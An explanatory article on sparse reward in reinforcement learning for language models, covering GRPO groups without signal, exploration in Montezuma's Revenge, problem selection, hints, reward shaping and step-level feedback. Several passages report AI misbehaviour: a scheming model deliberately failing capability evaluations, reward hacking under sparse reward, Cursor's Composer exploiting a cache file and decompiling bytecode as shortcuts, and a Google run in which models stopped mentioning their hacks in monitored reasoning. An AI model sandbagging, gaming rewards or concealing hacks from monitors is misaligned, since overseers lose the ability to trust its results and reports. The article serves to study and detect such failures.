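Evaluators can test whether a model can do something dangerous by giving it difficult tasks in a controlled setting, although a scheming model might fail on purpose. Anthropic and METR both rated the misalignment risk as low. If it is low mainly because models fail such tasks, that reassurance will disappear as models improve, and Anthropic will need much better evidence that they are aligned.

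## Why sparse reward is a separate difficulty

A check can be safe, cheap and always right, and still be almost no use for training. If Lean correctly rejects every attempt at a hard theorem, for example, the reward is *sparse* and doesn't show which attempt came closest. A *dense* reward separates better from worse most of the time. Fuzzy and crisp tasks can each have either kind:

| | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
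| --- | --- | --- |
| **Crisp task** | A video game with a running score | A hard proof that a checker judges only at the end |
| **Fuzzy task** | Chat replies that a reward model scores | A business strategy that its owner judges by profit years later |

With chat replies, the trainer gets a different score for every reply, but the scores may be wrong. With the proof, the verdicts are right but nearly all the same, so a better judge wouldn't help. The strategy has both problems, because its owner and the staff may disagree about what counts as success, and one profit figure has to cover thousands of decisions.

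Sparsity also depends on the policy. When Lean checks proofs of textbook exercises, the reward is dense for a policy that proves half of them and sparse for one that proves one in 10,000.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how often a model got useful feedback while keeping the task the same. They used a problem from the AIME, an American maths competition, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the right answer alone raised the rate to 10.2%. When a model judge also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, training raised it to 92.2%. The problem was equally crisp in both runs. However, the researchers tested only one problem this way, and they had to know its solution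 to choose the five intermediate results.

### Sparse, noisy and delayed reward

A *noisy* reward varies for reasons unrelated to quality, and a *delayed* reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Either can occur without sparsity. Forecasts in *FutureWorld* got their scores a day later, and the scores depended partly on luck, but forecasts with different probabilities got different scores. A reward can also be sparse without being noisy or delayed, as when Lean checks short proofs within seconds and without noise but rejects every attempt.

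Sparse feedback can sometimes be made dense, with some loss of accuracy. Meta's reward model for hearts could score every response, although people gave hearts to very few. Ordinary RLHF does the same with human comparisons, which Liu and colleagues describe as noisy and subjective.

These problems need different remedies. Averaging more results reduces noise, as in a trial with more companies, and an early measurement can shorten a delay. But averaging doesn't help when every attempt scores zero. The trainer then needs attempts that sometimes succeed, or feedback that distinguishes between failures.

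Noise also harms training differently from sparsity, because random rewards push a policy in arbitrary directions, while a reward that is always zero doesn't push it. Clay and colleagues gave a version of OLMo 3, an open language model, random rewards between 0 and 1 for its answers to 100 maths prompts. Its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell from 86% to about 32% in 400 training steps.

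### The cost of searching for a first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, but it may take much longer. When p is 0.01, the average is 100 attempts, and there is a 37% chance that the first 100 all fail.

The probability of earning a sparse reward by chance shrinks quickly as a task gets longer. A policy that guesses at 20 choices, each with two options, gets them all right about once in a million attempts, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With 30 choices, it succeeds about once in a billion.

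*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates sparse reward with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. At each step, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end, so an agent that falls at the last step gets the same zero as one that falls at the first. If the reward is N steps from the start, an agent choosing at random needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach it.

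More realistic tasks have the same difficulty. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) simulated a robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received no reward in a billion frames of training, although a program could easily tell when the object was on the right shelf.

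Pretraining makes many sparse rewards usable for language models because they don't start by guessing. A pretrained model that gets each of 20 choices right 90% of the time gets them all right in 12% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Longer tasks can make the reward too rare again, since the same model would get 100 such choices right only about once in 38,000 attempts.

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation:

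| Model | Chance of producing the quotation before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Qwen2-7B made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the quotation almost perfectly. Qwen3-8B, the largest model, was able to learn the quotation but could not find it by itself, so it never received a reward. After imitation training on the quotation raised its starting point to 42.8%, the same sparse reward took it to 100%.

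### Groups of attempts that teach nothing

In GRPO (*group relative policy optimization*), the policy makes a group of G attempts at each prompt, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 0 or 1. The algorithm calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

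If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failed one gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. The same happens if all eight succeed.

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, give the probability that a group has no signal as

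p^G + (1 − p)^G.

The first term is the chance that every attempt succeeds, and the second is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | No signal from 8 attempts | No signal from 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | Almost never |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 52.6% |

Larger groups help, but 64 attempts take eight times as much compute as eight. As many groups are wasted on very easy prompts as on very hard ones, though a policy that already succeeds 99% of the time has little left to learn from the easy ones.

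Hard prompts also limit how much the policy can change when some groups do have a signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that the size of the average update has an upper limit proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01, this limit is a fifth of what it is at p = 0.5. They offer the analysis as a simplified guide, not a full account of training.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often groups had no signal. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 200 problems from MBPP, a set of Python programming tasks, with four attempts per group. They found that 74% of the groups had no signal and 83% of all responses received a reward of zero. Training stalled for about 600 steps before the model made progress. Some of the failed programs were partly correct, but the reward did not reflect this.

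With the same 17% chance of success on every attempt, only about 48% of groups would have lacked a signal. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in certain problems or stages of training. The 74% figure comes from a very small model and small groups, so it does not show how much effort a large developer wastes.

Even a group with a signal can miss something valuable. GRPO directly reinforces only the correct attempts that the policy happens to make. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, work out how often a group has mixed results but contains no example of a rare correct solution. If the policy succeeds with probability p and produces the rare solution with probability q, this happens with probability

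(1 − q)^G − (p − q)^G − (1 − p)^G.

Suppose half of a policy's attempts succeed, but only 2% of all attempts use an unusual method that works. With a group of eight attempts, there is an 84% chance that the policy learns from the group even though none of the attempts uses the unusual method. The update may then make the common methods more likely and the unusual one even rarer.

Plyusov and colleagues saw a result consistent with this on problems from the 2025 AIME. A model trained with groups of eight was more likely than one trained with groups of two to solve a problem on one try. But it was less likely to solve the problem at least once in 256 tries, because some problems had become harder for it to solve.

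### Working out which step earned the reward

OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* separates finding a rewarded sequence of actions from remembering it and adapting it to slightly different situations. Remembering and adapting the sequence requires *credit assignment*, working out which actions in an attempt caused its result.

GRPO assigns credit crudely. As Mahrooghi and colleagues explain, when the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a 30-step proof goes wrong at step 25, the update makes the first 24 steps less likely too, even though they were sound. If an attempt succeeds despite a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour too.

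Over many attempts, these errors tend to cancel out, because useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures. But this can take a long time. If a choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,600 attempts with each option, by the formula used earlier to size a trial of companies. A long attempt contains many such choices, and some help only in combination with others.

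Learning from sparse reward is harder for language models because they take so many actions. Clay and colleagues count each token as an action and say a conversation of several turns could easily involve more than 10,000. They put the number at 250 to 3,000 for famous earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as Go and the video game StarCraft II. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a model's attempt can often run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives a reward.

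### How much information an attempt provides

A result is informative if it is hard to predict. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a reward of 0 or 1 provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit, the most that a yes-or-no reward can provide. At p = 0.01 it is only about 0.08 bits.

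A success provides far more information than the average, and a failure provides far less. When p is 0.01, a success provides about 6.6 bits but happens about once in 100 attempts. A failure provides about 0.014 bits, because it was almost certain. A trainer can therefore run dozens of attempts and learn little more than that the task is hard.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, provides far more information than sparse reward. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the maximum at 16 bits per token early in pretraining, falling to a few bits once the model can predict text well. At 3 bits per token, 100,000 tokens of text would provide 300,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length with one yes-or-no reward provides at most one. The attempt also takes more computation, because the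 model has to generate its tokens one at a time but can process existing text in parallel.

Reinforcement learning provides so few bits of information that it would hardly be worth doing if only their number mattered. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that these bits are unusually useful. A reward records only whether an attempt succeeded, while a worked solution also contains wording and other details that don't matter, and a model learning to imitate it has no way to separate them from the important parts.

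To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while allowing only 13 numbers (26 bytes) to change. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while learning from worked solutions with the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. Such a small change probably drew on skills the model already had, and the researchers note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. The experiment shows that a little information can improve a policy a lot when it already succeeds often, but not that a policy could learn an unfamiliar skill from equally few bits.

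### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, the best-known example of sparse reward was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms, collects keys and treasure, and avoids enemies. The game is crisp because the program keeps the score. But to earn the first points, a player has to go down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to a key. Salimans and Chen report that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Stanley and Clune (2018) report in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* that ordinary algorithms usually never left the first room.

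Researchers made progress in three main ways. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They trained one neural network to predict the output of another, whose weights were random and fixed. The predictions were poor on screens unlike those the agent had already seen, so the researchers used the prediction error as the bonus. To their knowledge, this was the first method to beat average human play on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally completed the first level.

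Salimans and Chen trained an agent using a recording of one successful game played by a person. They first started the agent just before the end of the recording, where it needed only a few correct actions to match the person's score. Once at least 20% of its attempts did so, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, and repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning. In the blind cliff walk, this method makes the training needed grow with roughly the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording, after two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors. Its average score dropped to about 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions.

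Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore needs no human recording. An agent that seeks novelty may leave a promising area half explored, then have no reason to return because the route back is no longer new. Go-Explore therefore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It repeatedly loads one, explores from there with random actions and adds any new situations to the archive. It then trains a policy on the best sequences it found, using a version of Salimans and Chen's method with randomness added to the game.

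| Player | Average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| --- | --- |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Best earlier algorithm under the same test conditions | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, given the character's position and items | Over 1.7 million |

The last score is also above the human world record of 1.2 million. These methods changed which situations the agent reached, and so how often it received a reward. None of them needed a better definition of success, because the game's score was already clear.

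A simulator made much of this possible. Go-Explore processed 30 billion frames and, like Salimans and Chen's method, could restart the game from a chosen moment. A company can't return to an earlier date and try another strategy, so the same techniques would be of little use for judging strategies by their profit.

In *Pitfall*, another Atari game, treasures are rare and many actions also lead to small penalties, so most algorithms learned not to move. Stanley and Clune call such rewards *deceptive*, because following them in the short term leads the agent away from a high score. Cursor's Composer made a similar mistake when it asked questions to avoid risky edits.

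### Is sparse reward an alignment problem?

Griffin suggests in a footnote to *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that sparsity "feels more symmetric between alignment and capabilities" than the danger of collecting feedback does. This is plausible, because an agent trying to make models more capable and one trying to make them more honest may both run hundreds of experiments that fail.

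But those failures may not be equally tolerable in both kinds of research. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each takes an afternoon of computing, a laboratory can make more attempts. It can't do that if the only direct test of an alignment method is to deploy a dangerous system. Sparse reward may therefore do more harm in alignment, where feedback can also be dangerous to obtain, even if it is equally common in both kinds of research. This argument rests on how the tasks differ, and knowing the size of the effect would require measurements from real research projects.

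Some alignment researchers treat learning from sparse reward as a capabilities problem, which they expect developers to solve on the way to much more powerful AI. They also think solving it would make people less likely to reward flattery from AI systems. When people reward a plan as soon as it looks good, they encourage plans that look good, whether or not they work. People could wait until they know that the plan worked, but they would then give fewer and later rewards. An AI system that could learn well from those rewards would not need training on first impressions.

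Better learning from sparse reward would help with mistakes that eventually come to light, such as a business plan that loses money. It wouldn't help with a security flaw that nobody finds or a safety assessment that nobody can safely test. It also depends on the system being unable to take control of the reward and reward itself without doing the work. It could make some proxies unnecessary, but people would still need to find out whether the work was good.

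Sparsity also affects which unintended strategies a policy can learn. A household robot might get a reward only if the floor is clear at the end of the day. Tidying up and throwing everything out of the window would both earn the reward, but training can reinforce only what the robot tries. If the chance of finding a loophole is one in 100 million on each attempt, a policy that makes 320,000 attempts will almost certainly never find it.

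That protection is limited because cheating is often easier than doing the task. If a policy solves a hard problem honestly once in 100,000 attempts and cheats successfully once in 1,000, about 99% of its rewarded attempts are cheats. If it solves an easier problem honestly half the time and cheats at the same rate, only 0.2% are cheats. A sparse reward on a task that is too hard can therefore teach mostly reward hacking. More capable models may also find loopholes that random search would never reach.

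Denser reward can create new problems if it changes the policy's objective. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of guiding a robot to a refrigerator. A reward for arriving is sparse, but a reward for getting closer may lead the robot into a dead end or straight toward a pet it should have gone around.

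## Giving more frequent feedback without changing the objective

A trainer can often give a policy more useful feedback while leaving the reward unchanged, by changing which problems the policy practises on or how much help it gets at first. If that isn't enough, the trainer can add rewards. Most added rewards can change which policy is best, so it makes sense to try the remedies in roughly that order.

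### Choosing problems of middling difficulty

A policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt gets the same reward, so it helps to pick problems that the policy solves only some of the time. Mahrooghi and colleagues do this with a second, small model called the Selector, which takes a problem and predicts how much the rewards for 16 attempts will vary. They measure this variation as √(p̂(1 − p̂)), where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, 0.24 when one in 16 does, and 0 when all or none do.

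The Selector scores eight problems drawn at random, and the policy usually gets the highest-scoring one. One time in five, the policy gets one of the eight at random, so that the Selector also learns about problems it underrates. The Selector needs only the text of a problem, so it can skip a hopeless one before the policy uses any compute on it.

The researchers trained five models on a collection of over 3 million maths problems and tested them on 5,000 others:

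| Model | Accuracy with plain GRPO | Accuracy with the Selector | Reduction in steps to match plain GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0% | 20.0% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.0% | 56.7% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini (4B) | 40.1% | 44.3% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 52.6% | 49% |

Both methods used eight graphics processors, and the Selector occupied one of them, so the comparison includes the computing power it uses. On a smaller collection of about 50,000 problems, where the same problems came up more often in training, the savings ranged from 26% to 78%. For the largest model, a method that simply uses stored past results did better than the Selector on this collection. All the problems were in maths, and none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

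Problems can be poorly chosen even when the average reward is near 0.5. If the policy always solves half of them and never solves the other half, the average is exactly 0.5 and no group has a signal. Mahrooghi and colleagues saw a milder version of this with a rival method that aims for a target success rate. It kept the average closer to 0.5 than the Selector did, but produced many more groups without a signal.

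On fuzzy tasks, rewards can also vary because the judge is erratic. If a model judge approves eight of 16 equally good essays at random, the prompt gets the highest possible score for variation, but the policy learns nothing from it. A trainer can guard against this by having the judge score the same essay several times and avoiding prompts where its verdict keeps changing. Mahrooghi and colleagues leave noisy and graded rewards to future work.

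Selecting problems doesn't change the reward for any attempt, but it changes how much practice the policy gets on each problem. It also requires a supply of suitable problems. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that its coding agent began to solve most of its training tasks, so Cursor selected harder tasks and created new ones throughout the run. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous version. For some of these, an agent deleted a feature from a working program, and Composer had to rebuild it and pass the original tests.

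The new tasks had new loopholes. In one, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both shortcuts with monitoring tools. Each new task needs its own check for shortcuts, even if the rule for giving rewards stays the same.

### Demonstrations and hints

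If the policy fails at every available problem, there are no problems of middling difficulty to select. A demonstration can supply the first success, as the recorded game did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Clay and colleagues tried this on the AIME problem where rewarding only the right answer had achieved little. Imitation training on the solution raised the success rate from 3.9% to 26.6%, and training with the same sparse reward then raised it to 85.9%.

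That is close to the 92.2% from partial credit. Each figure comes from 128 attempts, so the difference could be chance. However, the demonstration included the solution to the problem being tested, so the experiment shows that a demonstration can get training started, but not that the skill carries over to other problems.

Demonstrations can also hold a policy back later. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, compared an expert's solutions with reasoning that the policy wrote after seeing the correct answer. Their method works as follows:

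1. The policy attempts a problem without help.
2. A slowly updated copy of the policy, the teacher, sees the correct answer and writes reasoning that leads to it. The system keeps only reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. With that reasoning in view, the teacher goes through the policy's unaided attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next token.
4. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

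The policy never sees the answer in its own prompt during training, so it doesn't learn to rely on a hint that will be missing at test time. The table gives the best test accuracy that Qwen3-8B reached within one hour and within ten hours of training. Before training, its accuracy was 41.5% in chemistry and 30.5% in biology.

| Source of the training signal | Chemistry, 1 hour | Chemistry, 10 hours | Biology, 1 hour | Biology, 10 hours |
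| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 48.0% | 73.9% | 30.5% | 68.1% |
| Teacher sees the policy's own correct attempts | 66.4% | 81.4% | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| Teacher sees solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.5% | 78.4% | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| Teacher sees reasoning written from the answer | 73.8% | 82.9% | 55.1% | 69.0% |

In biology, using the expert's solutions scored almost 20 points higher than GRPO after an hour, but more than 10 points lower after ten hours. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the expert's reasoning and the policy's, and to the expert's solutions not improving as the policy does.

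The hints added less than the comparison with GRPO suggests. In chemistry, a teacher given only the policy's own correct attempts reached 81.4%, so most of the improvement over GRPO came from feedback on every token. This is expected when the policy already succeeds fairly often, and hints should matter more where it hardly ever does.

*Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) trains models to match descriptions of software flaws and cyberattacks to standard labels. One list has 944 labels. The system gives a hint only when none of eight attempts at a problem is fully correct. It reveals the answer and asks for a short explanation. It discards explanations that are wrong or poor, or that mention having seen the answer, then trains the policy to give the remaining ones in response to the original prompt. It stops giving hints for a problem once the policy starts solving it.

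This method scored 4.3 points higher than GRPO alone, averaged over four models and 12 benchmarks. Alam and colleagues gave no hints on one task, rating the severity of a flaw, because its verifier already gave partial credit for nearly correct ratings.

If a hint contains the answer to a maths problem, say 117, the model can write plausible steps that end in 117 without a valid argument, and they will pass a check of the final answer. A fuzzy task may have no agreed answer to reveal. An expert's example can help there, but the model may copy the expert's mistakes.

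### Treating a failure as success at another goal

When a robot tries to push a block to a red mark and misses, the trainer can change the goal afterwards to the place where the block stopped. The attempt then becomes an example of how to push a block there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) introduced this method. The policy receives the goal as part of its input, so what it learns from reaching many accidental goals can help it reach the red mark.

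"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates goal relabelling with a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the policy succeeds only if the whole row matches a given pattern. With 50 switches there are about 10¹⁵ patterns, so a policy that flips switches at random will practically never succeed. A standard algorithm could handle up to 13 switches, and the same algorithm with relabelled goals could handle 50.

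Relabelling works only if the trainer can check the new goal as reliably as the old one. A failed attempt at a theorem may contain a complete proof of a smaller result, which Lean can confirm, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is usually not the right answer to any other question worth asking. Relabelling can also reinforce bad actions when the outcome depends on luck. If a gust of wind carries a ball into the wrong basket, relabelling the throw as a success trains the policy to repeat a throw that would miss that basket without the wind.

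### A bonus that cancels out

When these methods fail, the trainer can add rewards for progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing the best policy. The trainer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which estimates how promising it is. When the policy moves from s to s′, it receives a bonus of

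F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the second step counts for 90% of its value, and a reward on the third step counts for 81%.

Suppose a robot is four steps from a refrigerator and earns a reward of 20 for reaching it. The trainer sets the potential at 10 where the robot starts and adds 10 for each step closer. The potential has to be 0 at the refrigerator because the task ends there.

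| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 0.9 × 30 − 20 = 7 | 6.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.9 × 40 − 30 = 6 | 4.86 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 40 = −40 | −29.16 |
| Total | | | | −10.00 |

The robot gets encouragement on the first three steps, and the last step takes it all back. The total is −10, the negative of the starting potential, because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

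Σ γᵗ(γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀).

The discounted bonuses would add up to the same total on any other route. The discounted reward for arriving is 20 × 0.729 = 14.58 on the direct route and 11.81 on a route of six steps. The bonuses lower both figures by 10, to 4.58 and 1.81, so the direct route is still better by 2.77.

Now suppose the trainer gives a bonus of 10 for every step closer and no penalty for stepping away. The direct route earns a discounted total of 48.97, with 34.39 from bonuses and 14.58 from arriving. But if the robot steps forward, back and forward again forever, it earns 10 on every other step, for a discounted total of 10 / (1 − 0.81) = 52.63. The robot therefore earns more by never opening the refrigerator. Ng and colleagues describe a simulated bicycle that had the same kind of bonus and learned to ride in small circles near its starting point.

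They also proved that for any bonus that doesn't have the form of F, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy. The theorem doesn't cover how quickly training finds the best policy, though. If the potential is highest in a dead end, the robot may spend a long time there before learning to go elsewhere.

Potential-based bonuses also do nothing for GRPO in its usual form. They add up to the same total for every attempt at a prompt, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A group of eight failures still has eight equal rewards. The bonuses are useful only if the algorithm gives separate credit to separate steps.

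Partial credit helps GRPO because attempts that fail in different ways get different totals, but those differences can also change the objective. Suppose a policy can always earn half the points for a problem, or try another approach that solves it completely 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. With partial credit, the first approach earns more on average (0.5 compared with 0.4), although it never solves the problem. Clay and colleagues trained a model to avoid the AIME solution, then gave it partial credit for intermediate results. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it solved the problem in 0% of attempts.

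### Rewarding steps or final answers

In reasoning problems, a trainer can give more frequent feedback by rewarding each step as well as the final answer. This is *process supervision*, while rewarding only the result is *outcome supervision*. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) summarises an influential experiment by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained verifiers to recognise correct maths solutions. Verifiers trained on people's judgements of every step did about 8% better than those trained on final answers alone. The verifiers assessed finished solutions, so the result doesn't directly show that rewarding steps is better for training a policy.

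Labelling every step takes a lot of human work. If a trainer can reliably check the final answer, it can instead estimate each step's value by having the policy finish the attempt many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. Suppose a policy has a 20% chance of proving a theorem. After its first step the chance is 50%, after its second it is still 50%, after its third it is 10%, and the proof then fails. The step rewards are the changes in that chance, +0.3, 0, −0.4 and −0.1, which show that the third step reduced the chance of success the most. The rewards add up to −0.2, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting chance of 0.2, so they are a potential-based bonus with the chance of success as the potential.

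Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a step's *advantage*, meaning how much it raises the expected reward, can serve as an optimal step-level reward. Using the expected reward after the step, without subtracting the expected reward before it, can give worse policies. For example, suppose a policy reaches a point with a 50% chance of success and then restates the same fact ten times. Rewarding each step with the current chance of success would give the repetition a total reward of 5, while rewarding the change in that chance would give it zero.

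These estimates become useless when success is very rare. If the chance of finishing the proof is one in 10,000 from every step, 64 continuations from each will almost certainly all fail, and every step will get the same estimate, zero. The trainer then needs people or a model to judge the steps directly, and their judgements may be wrong.

Jia and colleagues also ask whether feedback on every step is necessary. Suppose a game has 20 rooms in a fixed order, each with two doors, one of which earns a point. The trainer sees only the total at the end. Across many games, players who took the left door in the seventh room might score one point more on average than those who took the right. The trainer can recover the missing step rewards by fitting a value for every door so that the values of the doors taken in each game add up to its observed total.

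How well this works depends on *coverage*, meaning how often the existing data contain the steps that a better policy would take. If the old players chose doors at random, a perfect policy picks each right door twice as often as they did. But it produces the perfect sequence of 20 doors about a million times as often. Researchers had thought that learning from totals might require coverage of whole sequences. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of single steps is enough. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most proportional to

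H^(3/2) · √(C/N),

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of attempts and C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one take any step. In the game, C is 2.

The result is less reassuring for language models than it sounds. If H grows tenfold, the trainer may need 1,000 times as many attempts to keep the same limit on the error. Coverage is a bigger problem, because C compares steps taken in the same situation, and in a language model the situation is usually the whole text so far. The last step and the text before it then identify the entire attempt, so C is as large as the ratio for whole sequences unless the trainer can treat many different texts as equivalent. If the old attempts never contain a necessary step, C is infinite and the theorem puts no limit on the error.

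A policy that has to explore for itself has no guarantee of good coverage. For this setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies problems that existing algorithms solve easily with feedback on every step but that are fundamentally harder with feedback only at the end. Step-level feedback therefore looks most valuable when the policy still has to discover how to succeed, while feedback on final answers may be enough when it already has a good mix of successes and failures.

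### Feedback in words

A score for a step shows only that something went wrong, while a comment can also explain what to do instead. Singh and colleagues trained a second model, a critic, to comment on a policy's first attempt before the policy tries again. The reward depends only on whether the second answer is right, so the comments give the policy more information without adding another objective.

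| Method | Score on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
| Policy before training | 26.2% |
| GRPO without comments | 36.6% |
| Comments from an untrained critic | 39.6% |
| Comments from a critic trained on the final reward | 46.6% |

A critic's correct comments don't always help, because the policy may be unable to use them. Training the critic to raise the final reward solves much of this problem. But the best system uses a second model and a second attempt at each question, so part of its lead over GRPO may come from the extra compute. The two models together have 2 billion parameters and scored 46.6%, while a single model with 3 billion parameters trained with GRPO scored 41.4%.

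Cursor uses written feedback in a different way to train Composer 2.5. Suppose that in a long session Composer tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. It gets the error "Tool not found", carries on with hundreds of valid tool calls and finishes the job. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Cursor's method deals with it directly:

1. Cursor picks out the message where Composer could have done better.
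2. It inserts a short hint just before that message, such as a reminder of which tools are available.
3. Composer, with the hint in view, gives new probabilities for what to write next.
4. Training moves the probabilities of Composer without the hint towards the new ones, for that message only.

If Composer chose the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint, for example, the hint might reduce this to 1%. Training would then push Composer's rate without the hint from 30% towards 1%. The usual reward for the whole session still applies.

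Cursor used the method for tool errors, coding style and communication, but does not report how much it contributed to Composer 2.5's performance. The method can change the objective, depending on the hints. A list of available tools helps Composer do what the user asked, but a hint to write in a friendlier tone adds a goal that the final reward may not include. No theorem like Ng and colleagues' guarantees that adding such a goal is harmless.

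### The cost of grading written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it cheated. If training also rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to change what it writes without changing what it does. In one example, to estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on the reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

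The reasoning appeared to improve during training, as terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent. But the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 out of 1,000 to about 459 out of 1,260.

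This was only one run, and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. It is less clear whether that pressure also caused the increase in hacking, since hacking often grows during training anyway.

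The Google run doesn't show that rewarding correct steps in a maths solution has the same effect. But step rewards also give a model an incentive to write reasoning that looks right to the grader, even if it's wrong. One precaution is to reward steps in the work itself, such as a lemma that Lean accepts or a function that passes its tests, and leave the private reasoning ungraded.

### Which remedy to try first

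Before changing anything, a trainer can run the current policy 64 times on each of a few hundred problems and look at how the successes are distributed.

| What the trainer finds | What to try first |
| --- | --- |
| Mixed results on some problems, but all successes or all failures on many others | Choose problems whose rewards vary |
| Hardly any successes, but known answers or good examples | Use hints or demonstrations until successes appear, then only the original reward |
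| Hardly any successes, but failures that achieve other checkable goals | Relabel the goals |
| Plenty of mixed results, but long attempts and slow learning | Reward steps by how much they change the chance of success, or correct specific mistakes with written feedback |
| None of these works | Give partial credit for intermediate results that a program or person can check |

If the policy is getting more feedback, the share of groups without a signal should fall within the first few hundred updates. If it doesn't, the trainer can stop early and try something else.

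To check whether the added feedback improves performance on the original task, the trainer needs to test the model on a fixed set of new problems, with no hints and only the original reward. A model trained with the added feedback should solve more of them than one trained without it on the same total compute, including the compute used for selectors, teachers and critics. If the training reward rises but the test score doesn't, the policy is probably collecting the added rewards without getting better at the task. The trainer should also inspect a sample of the successful solutions for shortcuts, and not rely on the model's written reasoning to find them.

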